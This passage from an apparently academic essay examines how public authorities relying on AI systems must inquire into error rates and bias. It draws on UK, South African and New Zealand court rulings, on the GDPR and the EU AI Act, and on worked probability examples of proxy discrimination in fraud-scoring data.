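Huq argues that when officials rely on AI, the duty should cover the system as well as the facts of the case. In the fraud example, an official who doesn't know the system's error rates can't tell that 86% of flagged claims are honest. If she relies heavily on the flag to refuse a payment, that figure may be so central that deciding without it is irrational. The figure matters much less if the flag only sends the claim to someone for an ordinary check. Sales similarly suggests that the duty could require an authority to examine the risk of bias in a system it chooses to use.

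The legal scholar Paul Craig would go further and have courts review some AI-assisted decisions more strictly. Huq thinks the existing test is flexible enough, because a system's reliability already matters more when authorities rely on it heavily. Huq may be right about cases like the fraud example, but the test still leaves authorities a lot of room to avoid awkward questions about a system they have already bought.

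The duty of inquiry also fills a gap in data protection law. Since February 2026, people in the UK have had the right to be informed about significant decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data, to obtain human intervention and to contest those decisions. These safeguards don't apply when a human is meaningfully involved, even if an AI recommendation strongly influences the result.

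### What courts have decided so far

The closest court decisions of 2025 and 2026 were based on other rules. In 2025 the English High Court ruled against the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) over deductions from Universal Credit, the main British welfare benefit. Inside Housing's *DWP’s direct payments to landlords from Universal Credit ‘unlawful’, High Court rules* reports that the department's guidance let social landlords submit a request for a tenant's rent to be paid straight from his benefit and "have it granted without further investigation".

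The claimant, a tenant called Roberts, received £459.64 a month for housing. In March 2024 he learned that all of it, along with some of his other benefits, would go to his landlord. He replied that if the department had consulted him first, it would have learned of his genuine dispute over the rent. He could ask for a review afterwards, but that could take 50 days or more.

News Sniffer's *DWP program that automatically approves landlord benefit deduction requests ruled unlawful* reports that, according to the claimant's lawyers, no explicit policy excluded claimants from the decision. A computer program directed staff to approve the landlord's request. One of the lawyers said an official could in theory have contacted the claimant, but was very unlikely to.

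The court held that the process was unfair because claimants had no chance to object before the deductions began. The department also appears to have failed to inquire, since it could have learned the missing fact by sending a message to the claimant, who knew it. A right to be heard is therefore partly a way to gather information, often with little effort. The National Archives' *Debbie Jane Shakoor, R (on the application of)*, a 2026 judgment in a similar case, quotes revised guidance under which direct payment "might be appropriate" in some cases, so officials now have a choice to make.

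In South Africa, a grant for people with almost no income used automated checks of bank accounts and government databases. Gaffley, in *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant*, reports that the number of recipients fell from 16 million to 5.6 million by 2022, after the rules made applications online-only and often treated the automated result as final. A bank record may show that money arrived without showing whether it was a wage or a loan from a cousin. In January 2025 the High Court declared the rules authorising these checks unconstitutional. The government appealed, and the case was still pending when Gaffley wrote.

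In New Zealand, software confused conviction dates with sentencing dates and so misstated how many convictions a man had. The High Court thought producing the record was too mechanical for judicial review. Simpson Grierson's *Automation under review* reports that the Court of Appeal disagreed in 2026. But the ministry had already corrected the error, so the court left the point open.

An authority can also leave its officials too much choice. Mondaq's *Lessons for AI use by public authorities in Divisional Court's decision* describes a 2020 ruling against South Wales Police, whose policy on live facial recognition didn't make clear whom officers could look for or where they could use the cameras. New Law Journal's *Courts tighten scrutiny of AI and public power* (2026) reports that in 2026 another court upheld police use of the technology because clear safeguards governed it.

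### Necessary data and complete data

Two European laws seem to set opposite requirements for data. The data minimisation principle in Article 5(1)(c) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. Article 10(3) of the EU AI Act requires the data sets used to train, validate and test high-risk systems to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" in view of the system's intended purpose.

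The GDPR has applied since May 2018, and the UK has kept the same wording in its own version. Article 10 of the AI Act doesn't apply yet. Amendments that came into force in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists, such as deciding who gets public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already subject to safety rules, such as medical devices.

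The two laws conflict less than they seem to, because under both, the data an authority needs depends on its purpose. The GDPR's requirement that data be "adequate" sets a minimum, so an authority with too little data can also break the GDPR. To decide whether to pay a tenant's rent to his landlord, an authority needs the rent account and any dispute about it. It doesn't need the tenant's browsing history, so the data set is complete without it.

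A developer can often meet both requirements by collecting fewer facts about more people. Suppose 2% of claimants have irregular incomes. A random sample of 500 records will contain about ten such claimants, too few for a system to learn much from, but a sample of 20,000 will contain about 400. The developer can still remove names, addresses and anything else the system doesn't need.

The AI Act's completeness rule applies to the data used to build a system, not to everything in a particular claimant's file. Under a separate rule, the information that an authority later feeds into the system must be relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as the authority controls it. That rule doesn't mention completeness.

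The purpose test leaves some conflicts unresolved. A developer may not know whether a variable is necessary until she has collected it and seen whether it improves the predictions. She can limit the intrusion by collecting it for a small sample first and dropping it if it doesn't help.

It is also unclear how much a variable must improve decisions to count as "necessary". Suppose reading claimants' bank statements would reduce wrong decisions from 4% to 3.9%. Over 100,000 claims, that would prevent 100 mistakes, but officials or their software would have to go through 100,000 people's spending. Whether that is necessary depends on how bad the mistakes are and how much privacy matters, and neither law specifies how to weigh one against the other.

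How much information an authority can justify collecting also depends on how broadly it describes its purpose. "Preventing fraud" could justify collecting almost anything, while "checking that the declared rent matches the tenancy agreement" justifies collecting only two documents. The GDPR requires purposes to be specific, but an authority still has some freedom in wording them.

### When a sensitive trait predicts

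Sex, race and age sometimes predict how well someone will do a job. When they do, the principle of total evidence seems to require employers to use them, but discrimination law usually forbids it. In *The Principle of Total Evidence*, Schurz (2024) argues that the conflict disappears if employers look at the right evidence.

His example is a factory hiring someone to work a wood chipper, a job that takes a lot of physical strength. Men are stronger on average, so sex helps to predict who will do the job well. But the factory could test each applicant's strength directly. Once it knows how strong an applicant is, the applicant's sex makes no further difference:

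P(qualified | strength and sex) = P(qualified | strength)

In Schurz's terms, strength "screens off" sex if sex affects performance only through strength or through other qualifications that the factory also measures. A strong woman is then as likely to perform well as an equally strong man, and the factory gets the best worker by treating them alike.

Schurz's argument holds only if the factory precisely measures all the qualifications that directly matter. Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose 80% of the male applicants and 40% of the female applicants are strong enough, and a test gives the right answer 90% of the time for both sexes. The table shows how likely an applicant is to be strong enough.

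| What the factory knows | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| Sex only | 80% | 40% |
| Sex, and passed one test | 97% | 86% |
| Sex, and passed two independent tests | 99.7% | 98.2% |

After one test, sex still predicts strength, even though the test measures the right quality and is equally accurate for everyone. An employer who cared only about the prediction would prefer a man who passed to a woman who passed. A second test almost removes the reason for this preference. This supports Schurz's advice to collect more information about the qualifications themselves, but the conflict disappears completely only if the measurements are perfect.

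Schurz accepts that if an employer can't observe applicants' qualifications, the principle of total evidence supports using their sex to choose between them. Doing so raises the expected quality of the person hired but causes some unfairness, which he measures by how often a less qualified person is chosen over a more qualified one. He also doubts that choosing at random would be fairer.

Suppose one man and one woman apply and there is no test. Always choosing the man gives an 80% chance of hiring someone strong enough, compared with 60% for tossing a coin. It passes over a better-qualified woman 8% of the time, while tossing a coin passes over the better-qualified applicant 28% of the time, so the coin toss is much less fair by Schurz's measure.

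But his measure leaves out who the mistakes affect. When the factory always chooses the man, every mistake harms a woman, and no woman can get the job if a man applies, however strong she is. If it flips a coin instead, the mistakes harm women 4% of the time and men 24% of the time. Someone could reasonably prefer the coin because it gives everyone a chance, even though it makes more mistakes.

Discrimination law mostly avoids this calculation. In the UK and the EU, an employer usually can't reject a woman because of her sex, even if the statistics it relies on are correct. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an open-ended exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums, although sex helps to predict claims. UK law does, however, allow unequal treatment by age if it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, and a decision about a state pension has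 to take age into account.

The traits these bans cover may still be relevant in Carnap's sense. The bans restrict how people may use the evidence, and society accepts some less accurate predictions as a result. An official could know an applicant's sex and give it no weight, but knowing it might influence her anyway, so the obvious precaution is to remove it from the file.

### Why removing a trait may not be enough

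A system can reproduce the effect of a trait it was never given, because other facts are correlated with that trait. Suppose there are two groups of 10,000 claimants, and 2% of each group commit fraud. Investigators checked a random 20% of group A but only 10% of group B, so they found 40 frauds in group A and 20 in group B. A system that learns from these records, and treats everyone who wasn't caught as honest, will rate group A as twice as risky.

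The developer notices this and removes the group from the data, but keeps the region where each person lives. Four fifths of group A and one fifth of group B live in the north. Each region has 10,000 claimants, and of the 60 known frauds, 36 were in the north and 24 in the south. The system will therefore rate northerners as 50% riskier than southerners. People in group A will still get higher scores on average, although both groups and both regions have the same rate of fraud.

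Knowing the group can help to fix this. Since investigators checked a fifth of group A, each fraud they found there represents about five. Each fraud they found in group B represents about ten. Counting them this way gives 32 × 5 + 4 × 10 = 200 frauds in the north and 8 × 5 + 16 × 10 = 200 in the south, so the difference disappears. (If the records show exactly who was checked, the developer can get the same result by comparing frauds found with checks made in each region.)

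Adding the group without this correction would make the bias worse. The system would give members of group A a risk of 0.4% and members of group B a risk of 0.2%, matching the faulty records. These scores would pass the statistical part of Schurz's test for fairness, which requires that knowing someone's group doesn't help predict the outcome once the score is known, though Schurz separately rules out letting a trait affect the score directly. The test still needs an accurate record of outcomes, and these records include only the frauds that investigators found.

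Authorities also need information about sensitive traits to discover bias. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, describes a DWP system, trained on past fraudulent claims, that flags risky requests for advance payments for staff to review. The department's analyses found statistically significant differences in referrals and outcomes by age, reported illness, nationality and whether the claimant was part of a couple. It could find these differences only because it had data on those traits. They give the department a reason to look further, but they don't prove that the system is biased, since rates of fraud may differ between the groups.

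The AI Act makes some allowance for this. As adopted in 2024, Article 10(5) lets developers of high-risk systems use sensitive personal data, such as data on race or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including artificial or anonymous data, wouldn't work, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. Data on sex and age isn't in this category, so the GDPR's ordinary rules apply to it.

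An authority can therefore keep a trait out of individual decisions and still use it to check the system. A separate team could hold the information about groups A and B, which the officials who decide claims would never see, and compare the system's errors in each group. The team could also investigate a random sample of 2,000 claims from each group. It would find about 40 frauds in each sample, and the department would learn that its old records were misleading.
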